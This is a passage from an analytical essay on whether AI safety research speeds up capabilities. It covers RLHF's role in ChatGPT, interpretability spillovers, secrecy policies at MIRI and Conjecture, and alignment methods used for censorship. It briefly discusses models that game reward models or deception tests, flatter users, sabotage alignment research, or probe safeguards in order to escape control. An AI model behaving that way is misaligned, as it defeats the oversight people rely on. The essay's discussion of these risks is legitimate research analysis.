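score − *β* × log(new model's probability of the answer ÷ step 1 model's probability of it)

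The penalty grows as the model drifts from the step 1 model, and *β* controls how fast it grows. Without a penalty, the model may learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly.

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write themselves, so the comparisons in step 2 can train a model to do better than the demonstrations in step 1. Developers want this because it makes a better product, and safety researchers want it because people may one day have to supervise systems more skilled than they are.

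### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015, and explains his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't easily judge the consequences of some actions and a system might behave well only until it could get away with something worse. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to weren't interested in these problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. Christiano wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start on the harder problems.

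Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered using feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start. The resulting paper, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind researchers, used this feedback to train agents in simple simulated environments. A language-model prototype that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the work that produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

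ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, which its developers justified partly on safety grounds, according to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was developing WebGPT at OpenAI when Ngo worked there. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers with safety motives joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January.

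Safety research also gave OpenAI a reason to build larger language models. Ngo quotes an interview from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in which Amodei said in 2019 that the company wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that the team struggled to make models follow instructions and decided to make them stronger. People usually worry about capability work influencing the safety agenda, but here the influence ran the other way. Safety probably wasn't the only influence. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, and Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

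Ngo relies partly on memory and private conversations, and he wrote his account to hold former colleagues responsible. But Christiano, who had the opposite motive, describes much the same sequence of events at OpenAI. They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the safety researchers.

### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3.

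Nobody outside OpenAI could compare ChatGPT with an otherwise identical model trained only on demonstrations, so the two sides relied on substitute comparisons. One was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had gone through reinforcement learning against a reward model, and Christiano considered the difference in quality real but modest. But the first model had already benefited from human preferences, because OpenAI trained it on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. The comparison therefore shows only what reinforcement learning added. The two models may also have started from different data.

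Ngo cites OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. He adds in brackets that the larger model had already received supervised training, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only GPT-3. If the comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, the result would show that InstructGPT's training as a whole was very effective, but not how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitation. Ngo also reports Beth Barnes's objection that the result probably overstates the gain because OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters.

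The last substitute was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved erratically in early 2023. Habryka and Ngo take this as a sign of what happens without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF began as an outsider's guess. One commenter also pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly.

We can't tell from ChatGPT's popularity whether the free chat window or the new training mattered more, because the public got both at almost the same time. Some people credit the chat window, since software developers already had access to a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it hadn't become a sensation. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the version available for most of that time was text-davinci-002, and OpenAI released text-davinci-003 only a few days before ChatGPT.

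Both men also estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this unreasonable, but accepted that it might be right once he learned that Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment, which made the increase 2–5%. They still disagreed mostly because Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards advanced AI, and gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to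 RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

All these figures are guesses that both men made before most of the later investment. RLHF probably hastened the commercial race, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Christiano thought a better argument against his colleagues' work was that people with safety motives had helped train the language models in the first place.

### What interpretability has contributed to capability

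Interpretability ought to be useful to capability researchers, because an engineer who can see why a model fails has a better chance of fixing it, but documented examples are rare. People most often mention Hyena, a 2023 language model design for handling long texts. In an ordinary transformer, a mechanism called attention compares the words of a text with one another, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Hyena replaces attention with an operation that takes less computation.

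Hyena's designers, who were building a language model without attention, cited Anthropic's research on induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the word that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has introduced a Captain Orlova, for example, an induction head helps the model write "Orlova" the next time it reaches "Captain". A model without attention needs another way to do this. Interpretability research had identified a specific ability that the designers had to preserve, and they could test for it on small models before paying to train a large one.

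An interpretability finding informed Hyena's design, but the design may not have depended on it, since ordinary tests of memory might have exposed the same weakness. Transformers also remain the standard design, so Hyena is weak evidence that interpretability has sped up the development of leading models.

Some researchers go further and say that interpretability has led to no major capability advance that wouldn't have happened anyway. Others object that Chris Olah's work, which started much of the field, shaped how many engineers think about neural networks. Like the influence of a good textbook, this leaves few traces in citations. The sceptics answer that the most useful intuitions came from elsewhere, and that seeking detailed understanding has so far done worse than other research strategies in machine learning. They accept that this could change as the tools improve.

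The survey and citation data from Mosbach and colleagues point to a small contribution. More recent work has applied interpretability to training. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They used these patterns to find training data likely to strengthen an unwanted trait, and to reduce how much of the trait a model picked up during training. This helps developers control a model's behaviour more than it improves the model's skills, though a less sycophantic assistant may also sell better.

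Interpretability may affect research agendas more through careers than through new designs. It teaches much of what an ordinary machine learning engineer needs to know, so a student who chooses it can still pursue either a safety career or a better-paid capability career. Its projects also have clear boundaries and give quick results. Some people in the field suspect that companies fund interpretability partly to train engineers. Others who know these teams doubt it, and the students' own incentives are enough to explain much of its popularity.

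### The capability-externality argument

The usual case against work of this kind has four premises:

1. The method raises capability.
2. Other researchers would not have found it soon.
3. Faster capability progress leaves less time for safety research.
4. The method's safety benefit doesn't make up for the lost time.

Someone who accepts all four claims should conclude that the research did more harm than good. Defenders of dual-use research, meaning work that serves both safety and capability, have challenged each one.

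#### Raising capability and the negative alignment tax

Christiano accepts that RLHF makes models more useful, but denies that it adds much to the abilities that make AI dangerous. He thinks it speeds up progress mainly indirectly, by making AI more profitable. He compares refusing to do such work with lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that people will resent taxes more. The comparison is a fair criticism of keeping products bad on purpose, but it doesn't show that the indirect effect is small. Critics worry about that effect in the case of ChatGPT.

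Optimists see the gain in usefulness as an advantage. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up, or the extra cost it takes on, to make a system safer. The tax is negative if the safer system also performs better. Companies under commercial pressure will adopt a method with a negative tax without being persuaded. RLHF is the standard example, since it made language models less likely to produce harmful text and much easier to use.

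Whether the tax is negative depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose an untuned model completes 40 of 100 tasks. After training to be helpful it completes 80, and after training to be helpful and also to refuse dangerous requests it completes 76. The safer model completes 36 more tasks than the untuned one, so the tax appears to be strongly negative. But it completes four fewer than the model trained only to be helpful, which a company that cared only about performance would choose. In this example, the training method has a negative tax, but the refusals have a positive one.

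A negative alignment tax today is also weak evidence about much more powerful systems. Alignment work may improve current products even if a safe superhuman system would be harder to build than a dangerous one. Companies would then have a commercial reason to do only the easy part of the work.

#### Whether others would have found the method

Christiano argues that somebody would have applied RLHF to language models once it mattered commercially. He expected Schulman's team to do it, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Several groups also worked on other ways to train models to follow instructions around the time of InstructGPT.

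Habryka wasn't convinced by the example, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka also claimed that no capability-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Ngo argued more generally that the "someone else" who would supposedly have done the work was often another researcher with safety motives relying on the same excuse.

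In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture rejects the excuse that others would soon have made the same advance, even when it is true. It thinks that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe should demand much stronger evidence before speeding up AI progress. That standard is reasonable, but the size of the harm still depends on how soon others would have made the advance.

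A simple calculation shows how:

time brought forward ≈ how much earlier the method arrived × its share of progress in that period

Suppose safety researchers publish a method six months before anyone else would have found it, and the method accounts for 10% of all capability progress during those six months. Without it, the field would have made 5.4 months' worth of progress. Later capabilities therefore arrive about 0.6 months, or 18 days, earlier. If the method would otherwise have taken three years to appear, and its share stayed at 10%, they would arrive 3.6 months earlier.

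Christiano's estimate for his own work fits this formula. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and 0.3% of those four years is a little over four days.

The formula assumes that the method speeds up later research. If the method only improves current models, most of the lead disappears once rivals find it themselves. The formula also leaves out investment. A method that helps create a famous product may attract money and competitors for years after everyone else has learned the method, which is largely why Habryka's estimate is higher than Christiano's.

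One reader of Christiano's post argued that the work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science matters by making things happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He is right that the reader's argument fails, but his reply also limits his own defence. If the work brought RLHF forward by only six months, safety researchers also gained only about six months to study it. A defender who says the harm was small because the lead was short therefore can't count the method's full safety value as a benefit.

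#### Whether faster progress costs safety research time

Christiano thinks holding back RLHF would have the same drawback as holding back agents, because progress would jump later, once people realised they had underestimated AI and invested more. Researchers call the gap between what is possible and what people have built an overhang. Christiano would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because companies would then have less room to increase their spending abruptly. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are closer to being dangerous, which bears on the dispute over frontier models.

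Ngo objects that people have used overhangs to justify speeding up almost everything. Each person assumes that something else will limit progress later, while another safety researcher is arguing for speeding that up too. Many people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could improve rapidly through better software alone. If it does, a shortage of chips won't cause the later slowdown that the hardware version of the argument depends on. This is a good objection to using the argument by habit, but it doesn't rule out an overhang in a particular case, such as the period before ChatGPT, when the public didn't know what models could do.

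Whether dual-use work helps safety depends partly on how much of the safety research can be done in parallel. *A note about differential technological development* gives a hypothetical example in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years however many people join, because each stage depends on the one before. Dual-use work that attracts more researchers would speed up the parallel research, but if it also brought dangerous AI forward by a year, the four long projects would have one year less to finish.

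The result depends on invented numbers. If the long projects took three years instead of 25, extra researchers might be worth far more than extra time. A commenter on the post complained that such reasoning is vague enough to support any conclusion, so researchers will tend to conclude that their own work is good. The commenter was mainly warning people who want to justify research they already enjoy, but the complaint is also a reason to distrust confident answers on both sides.

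#### Whether the safety benefit was large enough

Christiano credits RLHF with several benefits for safety. Debate and other proposals for supervising more capable systems need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements, and RLHF provided a way to train one. Researchers could also observe how RLHF failed instead of arguing about how it might fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually a critic of such work, praised the follow-up study on summarising text because the researchers had realised that the method breaks down if a model is optimised too hard for the reward model's score, and they measured when this happens.

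The later steps took much longer than Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with fairly small language models, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument that the work had little value, since safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that suited small models. Ngo is harsher, saying that to a first approximation the next step "never came", and that companies used AI feedback to replace human judgement instead of improving it.

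Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, replied to Ngo in a comment that researchers need RLHF as a baseline, because without one they couldn't tell whether a more complicated method like debate added anything. He also thinks that today's models could do much more damage than they do, and that people who call alignment research a failure take the models' good behaviour for granted. He accepts that progress on alignment almost inevitably speeds up commercialisation, but thinks Ngo should have examined the benefits as carefully as the harms.

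Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that his main complaint is about rationalisation. This claim is narrower than the externality argument, since people could have reasoned badly about RLHF even if it didn't do more harm than good. Irving, who has since moved to a government institute, is more divided. Ngo quotes him as saying that the arguments for doing safety work at AI companies are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

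Critics also worry that RLHF hides problems, since it trains a model to avoid whatever looks bad to people. Christiano points out that researchers can still study models trained without it. They can also train a model to satisfy a weak judge and have a stronger judge look for what the weak one missed, which produces realistic examples of deception. This helps researchers, but it doesn't help a company that sees good behaviour, assumes the problem is solved and releases the model.

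The second and fourth premises are the least certain for RLHF. Others would probably have developed it, though perhaps not for a year or more, and its safety benefit depends on later methods that are still unproven.

### Making AI better at alignment research

RLHF improved capability as a side effect, but some safety researchers now propose to improve certain abilities on purpose, because they expect AI to do much of the future work on alignment. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that successful alignment may require a lot of conceptual research, meaning research that experiments and formal methods can't easily check. Current models learn best where a computer can check the answer, so they may become excellent programmers long before they are good at conceptual research.

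Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny want to close that gap. They think people should hand over safety research to AI systems while those systems are still fairly weak, because weaker systems are less dangerous. For this to work, the systems must become good at messy conceptual questions sooner than they otherwise would. Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that this could also speed up AI in general. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's grasp of strategy so that it might, for instance, help arrange a pause in development. He warns that this could also make things worse.

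A critic of these proposals argued in 2026 that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and AI research in general. Models reason poorly about vague questions and are unreliable when no correct answer is available to check against. A method that fixed these weaknesses for philosophy might also help a model invent new AI designs. The critic's example is the discovery that models solve more problems when told to think step by step. This seemingly minor trick contributed to reasoning models, one of the largest recent advances in capability.

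The critic also thinks trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. Models still flatter users and sometimes depart from their developers' instructions. A more skilled model with these faults would produce more convincing alignment research, with mistakes that are harder to spot. Researchers who want to make AI useful for safety should therefore work on trustworthiness directly. Faster progress would also hurt projects that mainly need time, such as a campaign for a pause or technology for verifying how companies use their computing power.

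A researcher who had helped build a dataset on decision theory, the study of rational choice, replied that skills transfer much less than the critic fears. When this researcher proposed datasets to make models better at philosophy, capability researchers often said the datasets were too far from what customers ask for to be very useful. The researcher compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. An Ainu speaker could probably make models much better at Ainu, including at discussing ethics in it, without making them better at ethics in English.

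AI companies also spend heavily on general skills, so a few outsiders can add little to them. Philosophy gets far less attention, so the same effort could achieve more there. The reply's evidence on trust is that Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 was, which suggests that current models are trustworthy enough for added skill to be useful. The researcher was more worried about abilities that would help an AI escape human control and that companies have no commercial reason to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it.

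The reply is more convincing about datasets than about new training techniques. Philosophy questions mostly help with philosophy, whereas a technique for learning without correct answers could help with almost anything, and the researcher agrees that techniques tend to generalise. But limited transfer also weakens the case for the datasets, because practice on philosophy questions has to make a model better at real alignment research, which is a different task. Supporters therefore need the skill to transfer to alignment research but not beyond it.

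Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on philosophy questions and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then giving both copies a set of alignment problems and a set of ordinary AI research tasks. If the philosophy copy did better only on the alignment problems, that would be good evidence for the supporters' claim. Neither side offered results of this kind. Even with such results, people would still have to decide whether to trust conceptual work that they can't easily check.

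Ngo's history of RLHF makes him suspicious of programmes to make models better at alignment research. He thinks this is very similar to making them better at capability research, and that such a programme a few years ago might well have invented reasoning models. Marks supports a version of the plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. For that to work, every generation must be skilled enough to help and must not sabotage the research. A company could build a model that is skilled enough and wrongly believe that it would not sabotage the work.

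### How the methods spread

RLHF spread between the leading companies mainly because people changed jobs. When Irving moved to DeepMind, its leaders were more interested in agents that learned in virtual worlds. According to a passage from Mallaby's book quoted by Ngo, Irving knew that OpenAI had much larger unreleased models. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had doubted that such a simple method would work, but afterwards said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

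When Amodei and other OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, they brought similar ideas with them. The company's first paper described building a general assistant to study alignment on it. As Ngo points out, this meant creating a more capable system to have something to align. The aim may have been sincere, but the paper shows how easily a safety agenda can come to include building the product.

It mattered a great deal to RLHF that OpenAI had both safety and capability teams. Safety researchers could use the newest language models, and product teams could adopt a method as soon as it worked. Workshops are a much less likely explanation for how RLHF moved from safety research to product teams. ChatGPT came out about three years before workshops covering both agent capability and agent safety became common, and neither Christiano nor Ngo mentions a meeting where the handover happened.

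Open publication alone would probably have spread the basic recipe, though more slowly. OpenAI and DeepMind posted the 2017 paper online about six months before its authors presented it at NeurIPS, so nobody had to attend the conference to learn the method. But written instructions don't include everything an engineer needs to know. Christiano says Irving's team had to build a lot of software before it could apply RLHF to large models, and an engineer who has already built such a system can help a new employer avoid many failed attempts.

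Capability researchers seem to have needed only to read published interpretability work to benefit from it. Anthropic published its work on induction heads, and Hyena's designers could use the finding without access to Anthropic's models or staff. The 2026 dispute has taken place mostly in online posts and comments, where people from companies, non-profits and universities answer one another within days. If one of the proposed philosophy datasets speeds up AI research, a company could download it and start training on it the same day.

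## Rules on what to accept, disclose or withhold

Nobody can recall a dataset once others have downloaded it, so researchers who want to keep safety work from speeding up capability progress have to act earlier, when they choose a problem, submit a paper or decide whether to publish it. Conferences have tried to influence these choices through submission rules, and a few safety organisations now decide whether to publish instead of leaving that decision to individual researchers.

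### Impact statements at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a broader impact statement covering the good and bad outcomes of their work. It didn't count towards the page limit, and authors decided what to include. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) describes the official guidance as limited and mentions earlier research in which authors were confused about how the statements would be assessed.

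*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements. Most authors treated the task superficially and emphasised benefits over harms, according to a summary in the ICML position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026). The requirement was also poorly suited to catching capability externalities, because an author whose safety method happened to make agents better at long tasks could list that as a benefit.

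In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist. Authors answer many questions on it, including whether they have discussed possible harm to society. A checklist takes less time to complete, but reviewers can tell little from a "yes" about the quality of the discussion.

ICML still asked for an impact statement in 2026. It told authors that "substantial discussion is not required" where the implications are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning, and it supplied a standard statement for them to use. It also encouraged authors to consider particular risks, but Ball and Hackemann think the standard wording makes it easy to avoid the question. They cite 2023 interviews in which computer scientists agreed that they should think about unintended consequences but rarely did, partly because academic culture puts rapid progress first.

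All this evidence concerns what authors wrote and said. Testing whether the rule changed anyone's research would require comparing the same authors' topics before and after 2020. A large effect would be surprising, since authors normally write such a statement after finishing the experiments.

### Measuring the capability externality

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that anyone who claims a safety improvement should measure the change in both a safety score and an indicator of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising photographs or reward in Atari games.

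Their main example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike anything in its training data. Image models with higher accuracy also tend to detect anomalies better, so a new method has to beat that trend. The comparison amounts to this:

differential gain = change in safety score − (usual safety gain per point of capability × change in capability score)

Suppose ordinary models gain half a point in anomaly detection for every point of accuracy. A method that raises accuracy by four points and detection by two only matches this trend. Another method raises accuracy by two points and detection by five, which is four more than the trend predicts, so its differential gain is four. This second method improves the balance between safety and capability, but it would fail the stricter standard that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for cautious researchers, which is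 to avoid raising general capability at all.

The stricter standard would change which problems people work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and would leave accuracy to capability researchers. They would also steer safety researchers away from training models on users' preferences about tasks such as summarising and coding, because users prefer smarter models. That would rule out much of the work on RLHF. They answer the objection that some safety problems need more capable models by saying that other people will build those models anyway and safety researchers can use them later.

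But they don't want the two groups to separate. They compare safety researchers to security engineers, who work alongside other software engineers but concentrate on different risks.

Authors would do the measuring themselves, which leaves a loophole. A method for keeping web agents on task might make the agents much more useful without changing their exam scores, so an author who reported only exam scores would appear to have caused no externality. The test also misses indirect effects, such as investment that follows a popular product. Workshop organisers could close part of the loophole by specifying the capability measure. For example, the 2026 calls for Agents in the Wild invite papers on post-training and adapting agents, and the organisers could require those papers to report task completion and rule violations as separate scores.

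Ren and colleagues would require benchmark makers to report how closely scores on a new safety benchmark correlate with general capability. No survey seems to have counted how many makers now do this, but a count could use the 2026 reviews of 210 safety benchmarks and 40 agent benchmarks. An outside team calculated the correlations for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm in a July 2026 audit. Makers have little reason to volunteer a high correlation, because it would make their benchmark look redundant, and they can influence the figure by choosing which models to test.

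### MIRI's closed research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its mathematics of idealised agents, started a more experimental programme in 2017. Its researchers hoped to find a new foundation for AI that was easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment developers use to train today's models. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes a policy of keeping most results inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

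Nate Soares, who led MIRI, explained that staff couldn't just publish the harmless results because they didn't expect to know for years which ideas would be harmless. He gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which shows users how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and an alignment discovery of that sort would be safe to share. An engineer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

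They also expected secrecy to help them think. Some had noticed that they avoided promising ideas when they didn't yet know whether the ideas might be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. This is the researchers' own impression, and they didn't compare the quality of the ideas.

MIRI acknowledged that its policy of keeping most results private would make it harder to recruit staff, attract donors and get criticism, and that safety researchers elsewhere would learn less from its work. It still valued contact with practical AI research because it thought a lively neighbouring field tends to spark ideas. Under the policy, its researchers could learn from capability researchers while sharing few of their own results.

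In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame the secrecy. The expected loss of funding seems to have been manageable. Donors had given about $6.4 million that year, against spending of just over $7.4 million, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser.

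The loss of criticism is harder to assess. An outside mathematician might have spotted a flaw in the theory early and saved MIRI a year or two, but criticism might have changed little if the subject was too hard. MIRI kept most of the details private, so outsiders can't tell whether the theory or the difficulty of the subject was to blame, and someone who tries a similar approach may repeat the same mistakes. The benefit of secrecy is equally uncertain, because a programme that produced few useful results probably contained little that capability researchers could have used.

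Most of MIRI's research was still private by default at the end of 2020. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that from 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and public communication over research, partly because it had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time. By December 2024, MIRI (2024) described its focus as informing policymakers and the public. Nondisclosure presumably matters less to an organisation whose main work is public persuasion.

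### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote a more detailed policy in July 2022, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*. It covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), such as code or theory that helps to train models faster. The policy even forbids staff to reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training, since this might draw attention to the technique.

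Conjecture classes every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, while staff may discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another safety organisation. The project's leader and an "infohazard coordinator" choose the level together. The first coordinator was Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. Anyone who deliberately leaks protected information, including a senior manager, loses their job.

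Conjecture restricts secrets within the company because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance that nobody leaks = *p*ⁿ

With 30 people who are each 95% reliable, the chance is only 21%. At 99% it is 74%.

Under Conjecture's policy, it is much easier to make a project secret than to release it. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. To make a private project public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. When Conjecture published the policy, it was considering Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, as these outside reviewers, but hadn't confirmed anyone. The reviewers would provide some of the criticism that a secret project misses, but they would see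 a project only when its members already wanted to release it.

Conjecture acknowledged that limiting disclosure would hinder its own researchers, who benefit from asking many people about their work. It estimated that 99% of ideas are useful only because they stimulate other people's thinking. It also hoped that a written policy would encourage cooperation, since two organisations with similar rules could talk more freely about sensitive work. At a workshop, a Conjecture researcher could in principle discuss a private project with someone from an approved group. Staff doing secret work could generally say only that they were doing some. If someone asked directly, they were supposed to say that a policy kept them from saying more.

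The company planned to review the policy every quarter, but it doesn't seem to have published an account of how well the policy worked. Its 2023 argument against accelerating AI suggests it still held the view behind the policy. Outsiders could hardly judge the results, because they couldn't distinguish a project that had been kept secret from one that never existed.

### The debate over publishing interpretability research

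The argument over secrecy spread to a larger field in 2023. Two new language-model designs, Hyena and Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), drew on Anthropic's published research into induction heads, and some safety researchers on Twitter worried that interpretability had now contributed to capability.

The *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that the externalities of interpretability research are a strong argument against publishing most good work in the field, though its author doubted that H3 itself would bring powerful AI much closer. A commenter replied that H3 should change few minds because similar papers had appeared before.

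Nate Soares argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the need for secrecy depends on how far interpretability has advanced. He thought the field was not yet close to discoveries that would greatly improve capability, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected researchers to find such improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, and thought they would then need to work in private. He favoured a network of people at different organisations who shared results freely and promised not to use them to advance the most capable models. He considered it much more important to stop open publication of direct capability research.

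One reader objected that Soares was treating interpretability as a search for a few great insights. If it is also a set of software tools, secrecy does far more harm, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, within five years, everyone could easily inspect their models and routinely did so. Others would reject that trade if they thought six months of safety research was worth more than better tools.

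Other researchers proposed varying the audience with the risk. An author could send a fundamental discovery about how neural networks work to a few trusted colleagues first, but post another example of a known mechanism openly. For work between these extremes, the author could choose a safety forum, where readers are more likely to care about alignment, before a general conference. The proposal's supporters warned that a record of harmless papers doesn't show that the next one is safe, since one discovery may matter more than all the others.

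Researchers also have a reason unrelated to capability for withholding some work. If a developer trains a model against every published test for deception, the model may learn to pass those tests without becoming honest. Keeping a few tests private would help researchers notice this.

Neel Nanda thought the choice of research problem mattered more than the decision to publish. He wanted a large field with many academics, including some excited about capability, and said that newcomers worried far too much about doing harm. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, argued that work too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing at all, because it may leak or inspire imitators. Under both positions, researchers make the decision at the start of a project, when changing course is easy, but they have to judge the risk before they know what they will find.

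Nobody imposed a common rule, and researchers mostly published openly, as interpretability's lead among safety topics at the main conferences suggests. Paper counts don't show how many important results researchers withheld. Anthropic, for example, has said that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases.

### Topics that competitors can share

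Companies can share some information with their rivals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers can work together with little risk to their competitive position. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information and standards. An accident hurts both manufacturers if it makes people afraid to fly.

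Companies could share risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must take action. They could also share methods for evaluating risks, ways to prove that they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets, and filters that remove weapons-related material from training data.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the priorities after a two-day meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, acting in a personal capacity. A steering committee and the participants commented on several drafts. The priorities therefore reflect broad agreement among experts, but they don't bind the companies.

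Whether rivals have a mutual interest in sharing research is a separate criterion from how much the research advances capabilities. A method that makes agents more reliable could be excellent safety research, but it would also help a company sell agents, giving the company a reason to withhold it. If researchers chose topics only because rivals could share them, they might favour thresholds and incident reports over the training methods that make models safer.

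Even thresholds are less neutral than the aviation comparison suggests. A strict limit on hacking ability would first restrict the company with the most capable model, and its rivals might welcome that. The Consensus also calls for measures of how far AI has automated AI research, but METR's assessment of Anthropic has shown how reluctant a company can be to release such evidence. Rival companies may agree that a risk matters but still refuse to share the data needed to measure it.

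It is too early to say whether the 2026 document has changed research or cooperation. Its contributors don't expect research alone to be enough. They say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

A filter that removes weapons research from training data can also remove accounts of a political massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods are dual-use because they make a model follow whatever values its controller chooses. They call the use of these methods misuse when the result violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful people or companies at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision.

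Developers can censor a chatbot during training, testing and use. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. For later training and testing, China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Filters can also act while a chatbot is in use, and journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

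Private companies can do the same. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. The changes apparently came from the system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

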